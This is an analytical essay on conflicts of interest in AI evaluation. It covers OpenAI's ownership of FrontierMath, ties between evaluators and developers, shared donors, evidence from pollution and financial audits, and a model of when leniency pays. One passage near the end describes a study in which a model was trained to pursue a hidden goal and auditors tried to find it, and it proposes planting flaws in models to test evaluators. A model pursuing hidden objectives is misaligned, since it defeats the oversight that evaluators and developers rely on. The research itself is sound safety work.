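On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, up from about 2% for earlier models. The same day, Epoch AI, the nonprofit research group that built the test, acknowledged for the first time that OpenAI had supported the work. Critics have since objected to several other evaluators' ties to developers. Such cases can show that a tie existed and that the rules of the time missed it, but not that the tie changed a result or how common such ties are.

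### FrontierMath and OpenAI

OpenAI commissioned the 300 problems that form the core of the FrontierMath benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI owns the problems and has the solutions to all but 50 of them. Epoch can test any company's model on the problems and publish the scores, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else. Unlike its competitors, OpenAI could therefore run the test in-house at any time.

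No shared rule for evaluators required Epoch to reveal any of this, since AEF-1 was still a year away. Epoch's contract restricted disclosure by requiring OpenAI's permission before Epoch could name it in public. Epoch asked for permission before it launched the benchmark in November 2024 but received it only ahead of the o3 announcement. It then added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support, without mentioning that OpenAI owned the problems or could read the answers. Epoch explained OpenAI's ownership and access early in 2025, after a complaint titled *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* appeared on the forum LessWrong.

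More than 60 mathematicians created the problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Contributors had signed non-disclosure agreements and been told not to email about the problems or type them into online editors, which suggested that no AI company would see them. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied on the forum that Epoch had told some of the mathematicians, though not systematically, that an AI lab was funding the work, but had not named the lab. The complaint's author believed that even some of the paper's named authors did not know about OpenAI's funding.

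Epoch's two accounts of the contract differ slightly. Besiroglu wrote that it specifically prevented Epoch from disclosing the funding source and OpenAI's access to the data. Epoch later stated that the agreement had not stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. Both can be true if the contract required Epoch to keep secret only OpenAI's name and the details of its access. In that case, Epoch could have told every contributor that an AI company was involved, and most of them would have known to ask for details.

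Critics worried that OpenAI had trained o3 on the answers. Besiroglu said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to. Commenters wanted this in writing, though one contributor doubted that a written agreement would help much, since nobody outside OpenAI could check. Another criticism applies even if OpenAI kept its word. A company can run a hard test on many small experimental models to see which design changes work, and use the scores to steer its research without training on a single question. Some contributors probably thought they were helping to build an early warning of dangerous capabilities, but on this view they had helped a developer reach those capabilities sooner.

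Not everyone thought this was serious. One commenter explained the objection but still thought the benchmark was good on balance, because it lets the public see how fast AI is improving. Epoch's lead mathematician thought that o3's score was genuine and that OpenAI had no incentive to lie about its internal results. The claim about incentives is hard to accept, given that OpenAI used the score to promote o3. But he also wrote that Epoch couldn't vouch for the score until it had run its own test of the model on a holdout set of problems whose solutions OpenAI had never seen.

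That holdout set was the best protection in the arrangement, but it wasn't ready. Besiroglu described it in a reply as if it already existed, while the lead mathematician wrote that Epoch was still developing it, and Epoch said in a statement that it was finalising the 50 problems. So no outsider had verified OpenAI's 25% score when the company announced it.

Besiroglu accepted that Epoch should have insisted on openness with its contributors as a condition of the deal. Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to disclose both publicly. One commenter suggested that Epoch regularly answer whether it has any undisclosed funder, with "can't reply" as a permitted answer. That answer would have revealed a secrecy clause like OpenAI's.

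Epoch's disclosure is now much better. Epoch AI's *Funders* names each donor of $70,000 or more, nearly always with the amount. It also lists clients and collaborators by year, though Epoch may leave out engagements worth less than $30,000. OpenAI appears three times, once for the original benchmark and twice for work in 2026, on an audit of FrontierMath's data and a verifier for a newer set of unsolved problems. The client entries don't include amounts, so readers can't calculate the share of Epoch's income that comes from developers, though they can for Transluce.

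Epoch also discloses that it invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, within a diversified portfolio, so that it will have more money in the scenarios where its work matters most. The hedge is reasonable, but it gives an organisation that scores AI models a small stake in the industry's success. Epoch could reduce the conflict by naming the stocks or by excluding companies whose models it tests.

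### Goodfire, Anthropic and OpenAI

Goodfire, one of the four assessors that OpenAI brought in last November, has received investment from Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor. Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* publicly named Anthropic as a participant in April 2025 and included an endorsement from Dario Amodei. Menlo Ventures' *Leading Goodfire’s $50M Series A to Interpret How AI Models Think* described the investment as Anthropic's first direct investment in another company. Goodfire had also received money earlier from the Anthology Fund, which Menlo leads jointly with Anthropic.

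It isn't clear whether Anthropic still holds its shares in Goodfire. It probably does, because shares in a private start-up are hard to sell, but that is a guess, which Goodfire could easily confirm or correct. Bak-Coleman, who raised the case, wrote that AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic has kept it.

The stake is also small. Anthropic invested $1 million, or 2% of the round, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, a Chinese report that relays coverage by the American technology outlet The Information. The sum is unlikely to sway Anthropic, whose own shares are worth far more, and it gives Anthropic little influence over Goodfire.

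IT之家 reported that a senior OpenAI executive proposed buying Goodfire in the summer of 2026 for more than $5 billion, over four times its valuation that February, and that Sam Altman took part in the discussions. Goodfire's managers thought the company could be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several developers. That plan still gives Goodfire a financial reason to please OpenAI as a customer, and OpenAI could also make a higher offer.

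The AI Evaluator Forum's September letter would let a minority investor like Anthropic keep its shares in Goodfire, because it rules out only evaluators that frontier companies own or govern. The letter's condition on other commercial business is harder for Goodfire to meet. If OpenAI pays for the software platform that Goodfire uses in the assessment, or might buy the platform afterwards, the assessment is almost impossible to separate from sales.

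Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) found Goodfire's terms the vaguest of the four and objected to OpenAI and the assessors calling their work "collaborations". thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* advised readers to judge Goodfire's motives by its reported reason for turning OpenAI down.

The best defence of the arrangement is that OpenAI openly said Goodfire's findings were mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, as ITPro reported. OpenAI could fix most of the problem by calling Goodfire a contractor rather than an independent assessor, but the arrangement has not changed so far.

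### Moves between developers and evaluators

Bak-Coleman named several people who have worked for both a developer and an evaluator. Curi (2026) reported two more ties, one of them a marriage, in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, an article for the news site Axios. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* named another person.

| Person | Tie to a developer | Work for an evaluator | Reported by |
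|---|---|---|---|
| Luke Hewitt | Consulted for OpenAI on persuasion risks; listed as a contributor to its report on GPT-4o | Co-wrote a Transluce report on mental health that tested GPT-4o | Bak-Coleman |
| Tom Cunningham | Worked at OpenAI | Joined METR; credited on its Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI | Bak-Coleman |
| Page Hedley | Policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI | Runs Guidelight, which he co-founded | Bak-Coleman |
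| Nick Cammarata | Researcher at OpenAI | Works at Goodfire | The Information |
| A lead investigator of the Hugging Face attack | Married to Paul Christiano, who then joined the OpenAI Foundation's board | Investigated OpenAI's agents from outside | Curi |
| A former Anthropic employee | Worked at Anthropic until 2026 | Joined METR | Curi |

Much of this was already public, on personal websites, in OpenAI's documents or on evaluators' staff pages. The complaint is that readers of an evaluation wouldn't find the tie in it. Bak-Coleman noted that the completed AEF-1 checklist that came with METR's Frontier Risk Report doesn't mention Cunningham's recent job at OpenAI. The omission is consistent with the rule, because the checklist covers only people who work for the developer during the evaluation.

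A one-year cooling-off period might have kept Cunningham off the OpenAI parts of that report. The web page that Bak-Coleman cites for the move has September 2025 in its URL, and METR published the report in May 2026. If Cunningham left OpenAI around the time he wrote the page, he had been gone for less than a year when the report came out.

Hewitt's case comes closer to self-review, because he had contributed to OpenAI's account of GPT-4o's risks and later helped test the same model for someone else. But he had advised OpenAI on whether GPT-4o could change people's political views, which gives a person no particular reason to defend how the model talks to someone in distress. Readers who knew about the consulting could work this out themselves, which is a good reason to disclose it.

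The marriage is the most sensitive of these ties. A METR spokesperson told Curi that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. That answers the charge that an investigator was examining a spouse's organisation, but it doesn't show when OpenAI first approached him. AEF-1's specific question about spouses covers shares, not seats on a nonprofit's board. The investigators' report embarrassed OpenAI, which gives little support to the idea that they went easy on the company.

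A past job at a developer does not always make an evaluator lenient. PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan*, summarising an article in The New Yorker, says that Hedley presented ways to avoid a global AI arms race while at OpenAI. Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, reportedly proposed playing world powers against each other instead. OpenAI calls that description of the discussions ridiculous. Someone with this history might be too harsh on OpenAI. Disclosure helps readers whether an evaluator is inclined to be lenient or harsh, but a ban on owning shares does not address a grudge.

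AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from the leading developers are well suited to judging what models can do. This is largely true. A few developers employ most of the people who have helped train a frontier model, and those people know which logs exist and which results look odd. A strict ban on former employees would probably produce evaluators who are easier to fool. The shortage of skilled people is a reason to let Cunningham work on the report, but not a reason to leave out where he worked before.

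METR's policy contains a better test than AEF-1's checklist. In the passage that Bak-Coleman quotes, staff write down the full details of a potential conflict and how the person contributed, then ask whether a reasonable outsider who read all this would have materially less trust in the assessment. The question covers former jobs, marriages and siblings without listing them. Its weakness is that METR's staff have to imagine the outsider's reaction. If METR published what they wrote down, actual outsiders could answer the question themselves.

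METR moved some way in that direction in November, before Bak-Coleman's posts appeared, when it disclosed an evaluator's job talks with Anthropic.

### Shared donors and effective altruism

Bak-Coleman's broader charge is that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund the charities that create evaluation organisations, and that staff move freely between all of them. He exempts a few of the AI Evaluator Forum's members, such as the Center for Democracy & Technology. He argues that many of the others belong to a network that grew on money from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has made AI risk one of its main causes. Some people have held posts at more than one of these organisations, such as Rajiv Dattani, who sits on METR's board, used to be its chief operating officer, and was a founding adviser to Transluce.

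According to Epoch's donor list, Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, has given it about $48 million since 2022, including $22.7 million in October 2026. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gave $600,000 in January 2025. Tallinn also led Anthropic's first large funding round, in 2021. Epoch publishes his name and the amount, which is good practice, but the list doesn't mention his investment in Anthropic. None of the evaluators' published rules requires asking donors what they own.

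It's a long way from a donor's shares to a test score. The donor would have to care about the score, the charity would have to pass on the hint, and the evaluator would have to give in. Bak-Coleman offers no evidence that this has happened, and he doesn't claim it has. His question is whether the public can be expected to trust the arrangement. (He also built his map of the connections with extensive help from AI, and asked readers to report mistakes.)

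A donor could also influence an evaluator without giving any hints. Bak-Coleman expected defenders to reply that some of the billionaires have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles. That removes the donor's personal gain, but a charity that holds shares in a developer has more to give away when the developer prospers, and an evaluator that depends on its grants may benefit too. Evaluators could easily overlook this because nobody involved has done anything wrong.

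Bak-Coleman tries to make the structure look strange by asking how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and the charity were called "Carboniferous Giving". He also points to the tobacco company Philip Morris, which funded a foundation for a smoke-free world. The tobacco comparison fits badly because Philip Morris paid the foundation directly, which METR's refusal of developers' money is meant to prevent. The oil comparison is fairer, but many of these donors started giving because they thought AI might be catastrophic, and few oil investors fund work out of a similar fear about oil.

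Curi reported that critics in Washington have singled out some evaluators for their closeness to effective altruism as well as to the companies they would oversee. These two ties would tend to bias evaluators in opposite directions. An evaluator who wants to stay friendly with OpenAI might understate a danger, while one whose friends and funders expect a catastrophe might overstate it. The biases would not necessarily cancel out, since one could dominate in a report on safeguards and the other in a forecast.

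Shared donors and board members create a problem even if nobody is biased towards developers. OpenAI has chosen METR and Transluce to examine different parts of its work, and the Forum wants companies to let in several evaluators who can disagree in public. That plan works best if the evaluators are independent of each other. If two of them share donors, advisers and ideas about which risks matter, they may both miss the same thing, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

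In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht acknowledges that funders who cared about safety paid for tests of future dangers that few commercial customers wanted, and kept evaluation organisations running in the field's early days. Leicht still thinks the overlap could become a political burden because the conflicts of interest are so visible. Simply replacing donations with fees would be no safer. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warned that many assessors are small enough to become dependent on the companies whose products they evaluate.

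These criticisms have already affected the search for alternatives. According to Curi, some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing groups too close to the top companies, and alternatives include ordinary businesses and start-ups that already run evaluations. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese labs could review each other's models. Those labs would have a direct interest in the failure of the developers they reviewed, whereas the existing evaluators might have a distant interest in a developer's success.

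### Testing customers' models

Scale AI sells training data to AI developers and also ranks their models on tests it keeps private, which raises the problem Congress tackled after Enron. In *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, Bansal and Maini (2024) used the company as their main example of private evaluators' financial incentives and conflicts of interest. They argued that such evaluators can produce biased results even when they act in good faith.

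Suppose a company hires chemists to write practice questions that it sells to one developer, then hires the same chemists to write a secret test for every developer's model. The customer's model was trained on questions in the test writers' style and on their favourite topics, so it may score a few points higher even if nobody leaks a question or changes a mark.

The case for private tests is that public ones stop working once the questions get into models' training data. Scale's secrecy deals with that problem. It also means that outsiders can't check whether the questions favour a customer, so they have to rely on Scale in just the situation where it has a commercial reason to be generous. (Maini had an affiliation of his own to declare, and did: he was at Carnegie Mellon University and DatologyAI, a start-up that works on curating training data.)

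Scale's ties to Meta became much closer in June 2025, when Meta bought 49% of the company. A year later, Meta still included Scale in the list of outside testers it gave the Future of Life Institute, although "outside" poorly describes a tester nearly half owned by the developer. AEF-1 would require disclosure of a stake that size, and its clause on financial control might rule Scale out, depending on what rights came with the shares. The international testing vocabulary is less clear on this case, because it counts investors in a product's provider as first parties, whereas here the provider invested in the tester.

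Epoch also does business with developers whose models it scores. It lists model evaluations for Google DeepMind and xAI in 2025, and it aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants so that it doesn't subsidise its partners. Its clients also include investment firms that may trade on what they learn, such as Bridgewater's AI arm. Epoch says it seeks full editorial independence over anything publishable and discloses sponsorship and data access.

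One entry for 2026 shows why that disclosure is useful. Google DeepMind engaged Epoch to evaluate its "AI co-mathematician" on FrontierMath, a test whose core problems OpenAI commissioned and owns. Google was therefore Epoch's client, and OpenAI had a copy of most of the test. Anyone comparing the two companies' scores needs to know both facts. Epoch's contract once kept OpenAI's access secret, but Epoch has made it public since early 2025.

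## Experiments and field studies from other audit markets

Finding out whether a conflict of interest changed a report requires comparing the report with the truth, then removing the conflict and comparing again. Nobody has done this in the disputes over AI evaluators, but four economists did it with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Their trial is strong evidence that changing auditors' incentives can change what they report. Experiments on disclosing conflicts are less encouraging. Studies of financial auditing, credit ratings and drug research mostly compare assessors who already had different incentives, so other differences between them may explain part of the results.

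### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran their trial with Gujarat's pollution regulator (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). The state's High Court had introduced the audits in 1996. Every factory with high pollution potential had to hire and pay an auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollution and reported to the factory and the regulator.

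The system had several protections on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off a firm for false reports. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, a much stricter limit than the ten years the EU allows auditors of online platforms. But plants that reported a payment paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements.

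The trial covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions during 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new arrangement:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that this could happen.
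- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The last change differs from the contingent fees that Illinois bans, because the auditor earned more for accuracy, whatever the reading was. Legislators who ban contingent fees should take care not to ban pay for accuracy too.

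Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some of the plants that had kept the old system. For suspended particles, a common air pollutant, auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit, including 73% in a narrow band just below it. The colleges found 59% of the plants over the limit and 19% in that band. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

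The new arrangement cut these false reports by about 80%, but auditors still placed 39% of particle readings in the band just below the limit, while the colleges found 14% there.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once (15 of 34 in the second year), and these firms reported more pollution at plants under the new system than at their other plants. The improvement therefore didn't come only from more honest firms signing up. The gap between these firms' readings and the colleges' was also smaller under the new system, but that estimate was too imprecise to be conclusive.

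About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new arrangement (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The reduction was mostly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, an increase that could be due to chance.

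The regulator's enforcement practices probably explain this pattern. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. A plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest audit, so it had little reason to reduce its pollution.

### Which change made the difference

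The trial can't show how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced them as a package and had too few plants to test them separately. They also expected the parts to depend on each other. If plants still chose their auditors, those known for leniency would still win business, even with some re-checks. Without re-checks, auditors might keep a higher fee and do no better work. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the cost of taking the readings.

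Two findings by Duflo and colleagues suggest that checking auditors' accuracy, and not only changing who pays them, improved their reporting. Reported pollution in the new arrangement rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation at the start of the second year, when the accuracy pay began. Audit firms that had recently had a reading re-checked also became more accurate at plants under the old system. Neither finding comes from random variation, so both are weaker evidence than the main result. Still, they mean the trial supports outside payment alone less strongly than it might seem to.

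Auditors could be expected to go easy on polluters who choose and pay them, but the Gujarat trial measured the size of the problem and showed that a practical reform could fix most of it. Gujarat's auditors were apparently inventing readings, and there is no evidence that METR or Apollo Research does anything similar. An AI evaluator with a conflict is more likely to soften a sentence in its report or leave out a test, so an 80% improvement isn't a sensible forecast for AI.

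The experiment also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warned that the people doing the re-checks might eventually start colluding with the auditors. They estimated benefits of about $7,300 per plant against costs of $1,300, but acknowledged that the benefits estimate rests on strong assumptions.

Gujarat later adopted much of the package. According to 3ie (2019), a funder that supported the trial, the regulator approved random allocation, fixed fees and re-checks by academic auditors in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* also credits the trial with the 2015 reform. J-PAL is the four economists' research network, so both organisations have an interest in the trial being seen as a success. 3ie's list of changes doesn't include the accuracy pay, even though it had some of the clearest separate evidence behind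 it. Adoption doesn't show that the audits have stayed honest.

### Disclosure can make advice worse

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested disclosure of conflicts of interest with jars of coins. Participants called estimators guessed what each jar was worth after a brief look from a distance, and earned more for accurate guesses. Advisers examined the jars closely and suggested a value. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate. Others earned more when the estimator guessed too high, and only some of their estimators knew this.

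In his dissertation, Cain gives the numbers for a version of the experiment with 147 students. The jars held $18.16 on average. Advisers with no conflict suggested $16.48, advisers with a hidden conflict suggested $20.16, and advisers with a disclosed conflict suggested $24.16. Disclosure tripled the average overestimate, from $2 to $6.

Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011), in *The Limits of Transparency*, reported that estimators didn't discount the advice enough to make up for the advisers' exaggeration, so estimators earned less with disclosure and advisers earned more. The researchers suggested that an adviser may exaggerate to compensate for the discounting she expects, and may also feel freer to mislead someone who has been warned.

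*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) tested both explanations. The evidence for the second was stronger, because participants judged biased advice less unethical when disclosure came first. The evidence for the first was more mixed. Many advisers exaggerated more, but a smaller group held back because they expected people to ignore obviously inflated advice. In another experiment, about house prices, the estimators again earned less when they knew about the conflict.

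Disclosure can also put pressure on the person who receives it. Loewenstein and colleagues described an experiment in which advisers gained if people chose the worse of two prize draws. When advisers recommended the worse draw, 52% of people followed the advice if the conflict was not disclosed and 81% followed it if it was, even though disclosure made them trust the advice less. Refusing would have seemed like an accusation. The effect shrank when someone other than the adviser disclosed the conflict privately, or when people could decide alone or after a delay.

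Someone reading METR's report at home can distrust it without offending anyone. A government official who meets the evaluator every month may find that harder. This is a modest argument for listing evaluators' interests in a public register, so that evaluators don't have to raise them themselves.

### Later work on disclosure

Sah, one of Loewenstein's co-authors, repeated the house-price experiment and again found that advisers gave more biased advice after disclosure. But she found little or no effect on the people they advised, whose estimates were not clearly higher or less accurate. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, counts this replication as a success and lists no others. The evidence is useful but not decisive, because it comes from a single replication by a close colleague of the original researchers.

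In other settings, disclosure has improved advice. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure reduced bias when advisers thought their role was to put clients first, and increased it when they thought their role was to look after themselves. Sah and Feiler (2020), in *The Disclosure Penalty and the Altruistic Signal*, listed work by Church and Kuang and by Koch and Schmidt among the cases in which disclosure improved advice. Church and Kuang's research suggests that disclosure works better when people can punish biased advisers, and Koch and Schmidt's suggests that it works better after many rounds of feedback.

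Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argued that the experiments with positive results are often unrealistic because they make it too obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. Cain was defending his own earlier finding, but the argument is good and applies to AI, where readers of an evaluation seldom learn the true answer afterwards and an evaluator's bias may be unconscious.

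Competition doesn't clearly fix the problems with disclosure either. *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, by Deck and Tracy, reports another coin-jar experiment, this time with advisers who had reputations to protect. It concludes that mandatory disclosure can make conflict-of-interest problems worse, and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. But those clients were the people who needed accurate advice. An AI evaluator competes for the developer's approval, so competition may encourage it to favor the developer.

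John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review*, tested whether experts use disclosures by randomly deciding which of 838 reviewers at a medical journal would see authors' conflict declarations, across 1,480 manuscripts. The declarations did not change the reviewers' recommendations or their ratings of methods, conclusions and objectivity, even when authors had reported conflicts, according to Maderer (2019), in *Study*, a Carnegie Mellon University news release. The reviewers might have judged the papers on their merits and found the declarations irrelevant, or they might not have known how much to discount a paper for a consulting fee. A reader who learns of the METR evaluator's job talks with Anthropic faces the same difficulty in deciding how much to discount the evaluator's work.

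Disclosing a conflict of interest is more useful when people can compare the conflicted advice with other advice. In one experiment that Loewenstein and colleagues described, people gave a conflicted adviser less weight when they also had advice from an adviser without a conflict. This seemed to happen only if they received both pieces of advice at the same time, knew which adviser had the conflict, and could see that the conflicted advice was clearly biased. The AI Evaluator Forum's plan for several evaluators could help in this way only if at least one of them were free of similar conflicts.

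### Consulting fees and rotation

The SEC's disclosure rule of 2001 gave researchers data on what American companies paid their auditors for services other than auditing. In *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management*, Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) found that companies with higher non-audit fees were more likely to just meet or narrowly beat analysts' forecasts, which can be a sign of manipulated accounts. In *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) studied financially distressed companies and found no significant link between these fees and auditors' willingness to warn that a client might not survive.

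These results can both be right. An auditor might let a client overstate its profits a little but insist on a bankruptcy warning, because missing a bankruptcy leads to lawsuits and damages the auditor's reputation. AI evaluators have less to fear from a mistake, since a wrong judgement about a model may never come to light. Neither study randomly assigned the fees, and companies that buy a lot of consulting may differ in other ways. The case for separating consulting from auditing rests more on the reasoning behind conflict rules than on proof that consulting fees corrupt audits.

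*Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* (Lennox, Wu and Zhang, 2014) used unusually good data from China, showing how often auditors made companies correct their draft accounts. Corrections were more frequent in a departing partner's last year and in the new partner's first. A partner who knows that a colleague will soon read her files has a reason to tidy them up, and the new partner may notice what she missed. The three-year limit in Gujarat shows that rotation alone isn't enough, since it doesn't help if every available auditor is lenient.

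### Credit ratings and drug trials

Companies that issue bonds usually pay the agencies that rate them, which resembles a developer paying its evaluator. Duflo and colleagues cite a study in which Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and one by investors. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. This indirectly supports limiting the revenue an evaluator can take from one developer. Investors aren't neutral either, since those who already own a bond may not want its rating lowered.

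They also cite Griffin and Tang, who studied one agency's ratings of bundled debt of the kind involved in the 2008 financial crisis. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the team closer to winning deals, and the gap between them predicted later downgrades. Both teams worked for the same agency, which suggests that separating staff within one organisation can help. This is somewhat encouraging for AI developers setting up internal audit.

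In medicine, the Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) pooled studies of company funding and found that trials sponsored by drug or device companies were about a third more likely than other trials to reach favourable conclusions. The usual measures of a trial's quality didn't explain the gap. Companies may simply sponsor trials of drugs they already expect to work. They can also choose a weak rival treatment for comparison, or leave a disappointing trial unpublished.

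This is probably a closer match to AI evaluation than the fabricated readings in Gujarat. A developer that decides which models, tests and questions an evaluator may examine can get a favourable report even if the evaluator is completely honest. METR's narrow assignment at OpenAI is open to this kind of influence even though METR takes no fee.

### How far the results carry to AI

Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the trial's first year and hundreds of plants, so a plant could not realistically have kept every firm friendly. If only three evaluators can test a model for biological risks, a developer can give all three free credits, hire them for other work and offer jobs to their staff, so choosing one by lottery would make little difference. Duflo and colleagues thought that auditors in a concentrated market might have more reputation to protect, but added that recent American history suggests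 this isn't enough. They also suggested longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's books. The same reasoning applies to an evaluator who has to learn a developer's internal systems.

Gujarat's auditors also had legal backing, since a plant that filed no audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity. Even so, about 30% of the plants in the trial filed no report in a given year, and the researchers suspected that these included especially dirty plants. Without such a law, an AI developer that disliked its randomly assigned evaluator could refuse it access.

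The hardest difference to fix is that AI evaluations have no agreed true reading. The colleges could check a reading by putting the same instrument in the same chimney ten days later, but two honest AI evaluators can get different scores even on a fixed test of a released model. For a forecast such as METR's twelve-month view of AI progress at Anthropic, there is no test to rerun. A bonus for matching a second evaluator would therefore reward agreement even when both evaluators made the same mistake.

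| Protection | Strength of the evidence elsewhere | How far it carries to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment, central payment and re-checks together | Strong: a randomised trial, in one industry and one state | Partly; needs a legal right of access and more evaluators |
| Outside payment alone | Moderate to weak: consistent comparisons, no separate trial | Partly; does nothing about access |
| Re-checks and pay for accuracy | Suggestive | Well for tests that others can repeat; badly for forecasts |
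| Disclosure | Good evidence that it can backfire in the laboratory; mixed results across settings | Useful alongside an unconflicted second opinion; unreliable alone |
| Separating consulting from assurance work | Mixed | Plausibly matters more, since evaluators have few possible clients |
| Rotation | Moderate for individual partners; failed to prevent false reports in Gujarat | Limited by the shortage of qualified evaluators |
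| Limit on revenue from one client | Indirect, from credit ratings | Hard to meet with so few developers |
| Recusal and cooling-off periods | Not tested separately in any of these studies | Unknown |

No experiment appears to have varied who chooses or pays an AI evaluator and then measured what the evaluator reports. In research on AI auditing, Stein and colleagues compared audit systems in nine industries and found that public bodies tend to play a larger part where risks are severe, information is sensitive and a few companies dominate. They said they had not measured whether systems with more public involvement work better.

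An experiment of this kind is possible even without a true reading to compare against. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by David Rahman, in which whoever commissions the monitoring sometimes changes the thing under inspection and sees whether the inspector reports it. AI researchers can already do this by planting a flaw in a model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it, and three succeeded. That experiment tested the teams' skill. To test independence, researchers could give evaluators models with planted flaws, tell half the evaluators that the developer will decide on their next contract, and count how many flaws each group reports. Evaluators who knew they were in an experiment would take more care to report what they found, so researchers would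 have to mix the planted models in with real assignments, which would require a developer's cooperation.

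## Who should choose and pay the evaluator

The Gujarat trial simultaneously changed who chose the auditors, who paid them and whether anyone re-checked their readings. Proposals for AI usually change only one or two of these. A simple model helps show what each proposal would do.

### When leniency pays

Suppose an evaluator has found a serious flaw in a new AI model. It can report the flaw, or it can write a favourable report anyway. An honest report may cost it future work with the developer. A false one may cost it a great deal if someone exposes it. Five quantities matter:

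- F is the profit the evaluator expects from the developer's future fees.
- A is the value of continued access to the developer's models, apart from any fee.
- q is how much an unfavourable report raises the chance of losing both.
- d is the chance that someone exposes a false favourable report.
- C is what exposure would cost the evaluator in fines, lost clients and reputation.

The evaluator gains from leniency when q × (F + A) is greater than d × C.

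This calculation leaves out access. The evaluator expects $3 million in future profit from the developer, and an unfavourable report would raise the chance of losing it from 10% to 50%. The expected loss from such a report is therefore 40% of $3 million, or $1.2 million. Exposure for leniency would cost the evaluator $10 million but has only a 5% chance of happening, so the expected penalty is $500,000. Leniency is therefore worth $700,000 to this evaluator. Removing the temptation would require raising the chance of exposure above 12%, raising the cost of exposure above $24 million, or reducing q, the added chance of losing business after a harsh report, from 40 points to below about 17.

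Now suppose the evaluator refuses all fees, but early access to models is worth $2 million to it because the access attracts donors, staff and readers. The expected loss is 40% of $2 million, or $800,000, which is still more than $500,000. If the evaluator needs both the fee and the access, the expected loss is $2 million.

Anthropic's terms for outside evaluators suggest how valuable access can be to them. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, the company is developing three tiers. Evaluators in the first get a narrow task and need approval to publish. Those in the second see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can publicly challenge. The third, which METR has, adds employee-level access. SecureBio is in the first tier, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August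 risk report. Anthropic has said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and better publication rights after the review. Nothing suggests that Anthropic would reward a lenient review, but SecureBio knows that the company whose work it is reviewing will decide whether to grant them.

The model doesn't account for conscience, and many evaluators would report the flaw even if they lost money by doing so. The problem it describes is also most worrying for small acts of leniency. An evaluator runs a real risk of exposure if it fakes a score, but almost none if it changes "serious" to "notable", because nobody can prove that "serious" was the right word.

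The table applies the example, including access, to the main proposals.

| Arrangement | What changes in the example | Expected loss from an honest report | Expected cost of a false one | What pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses and pays | Nothing | $2.0m | $0.5m | Leniency |
| Donations only | No fee to lose | $0.8m | $0.5m | Leniency |
| Market fees with safeguards | Spot checks raise the chance of exposure to 15% | $2.0m | $1.5m | Leniency |
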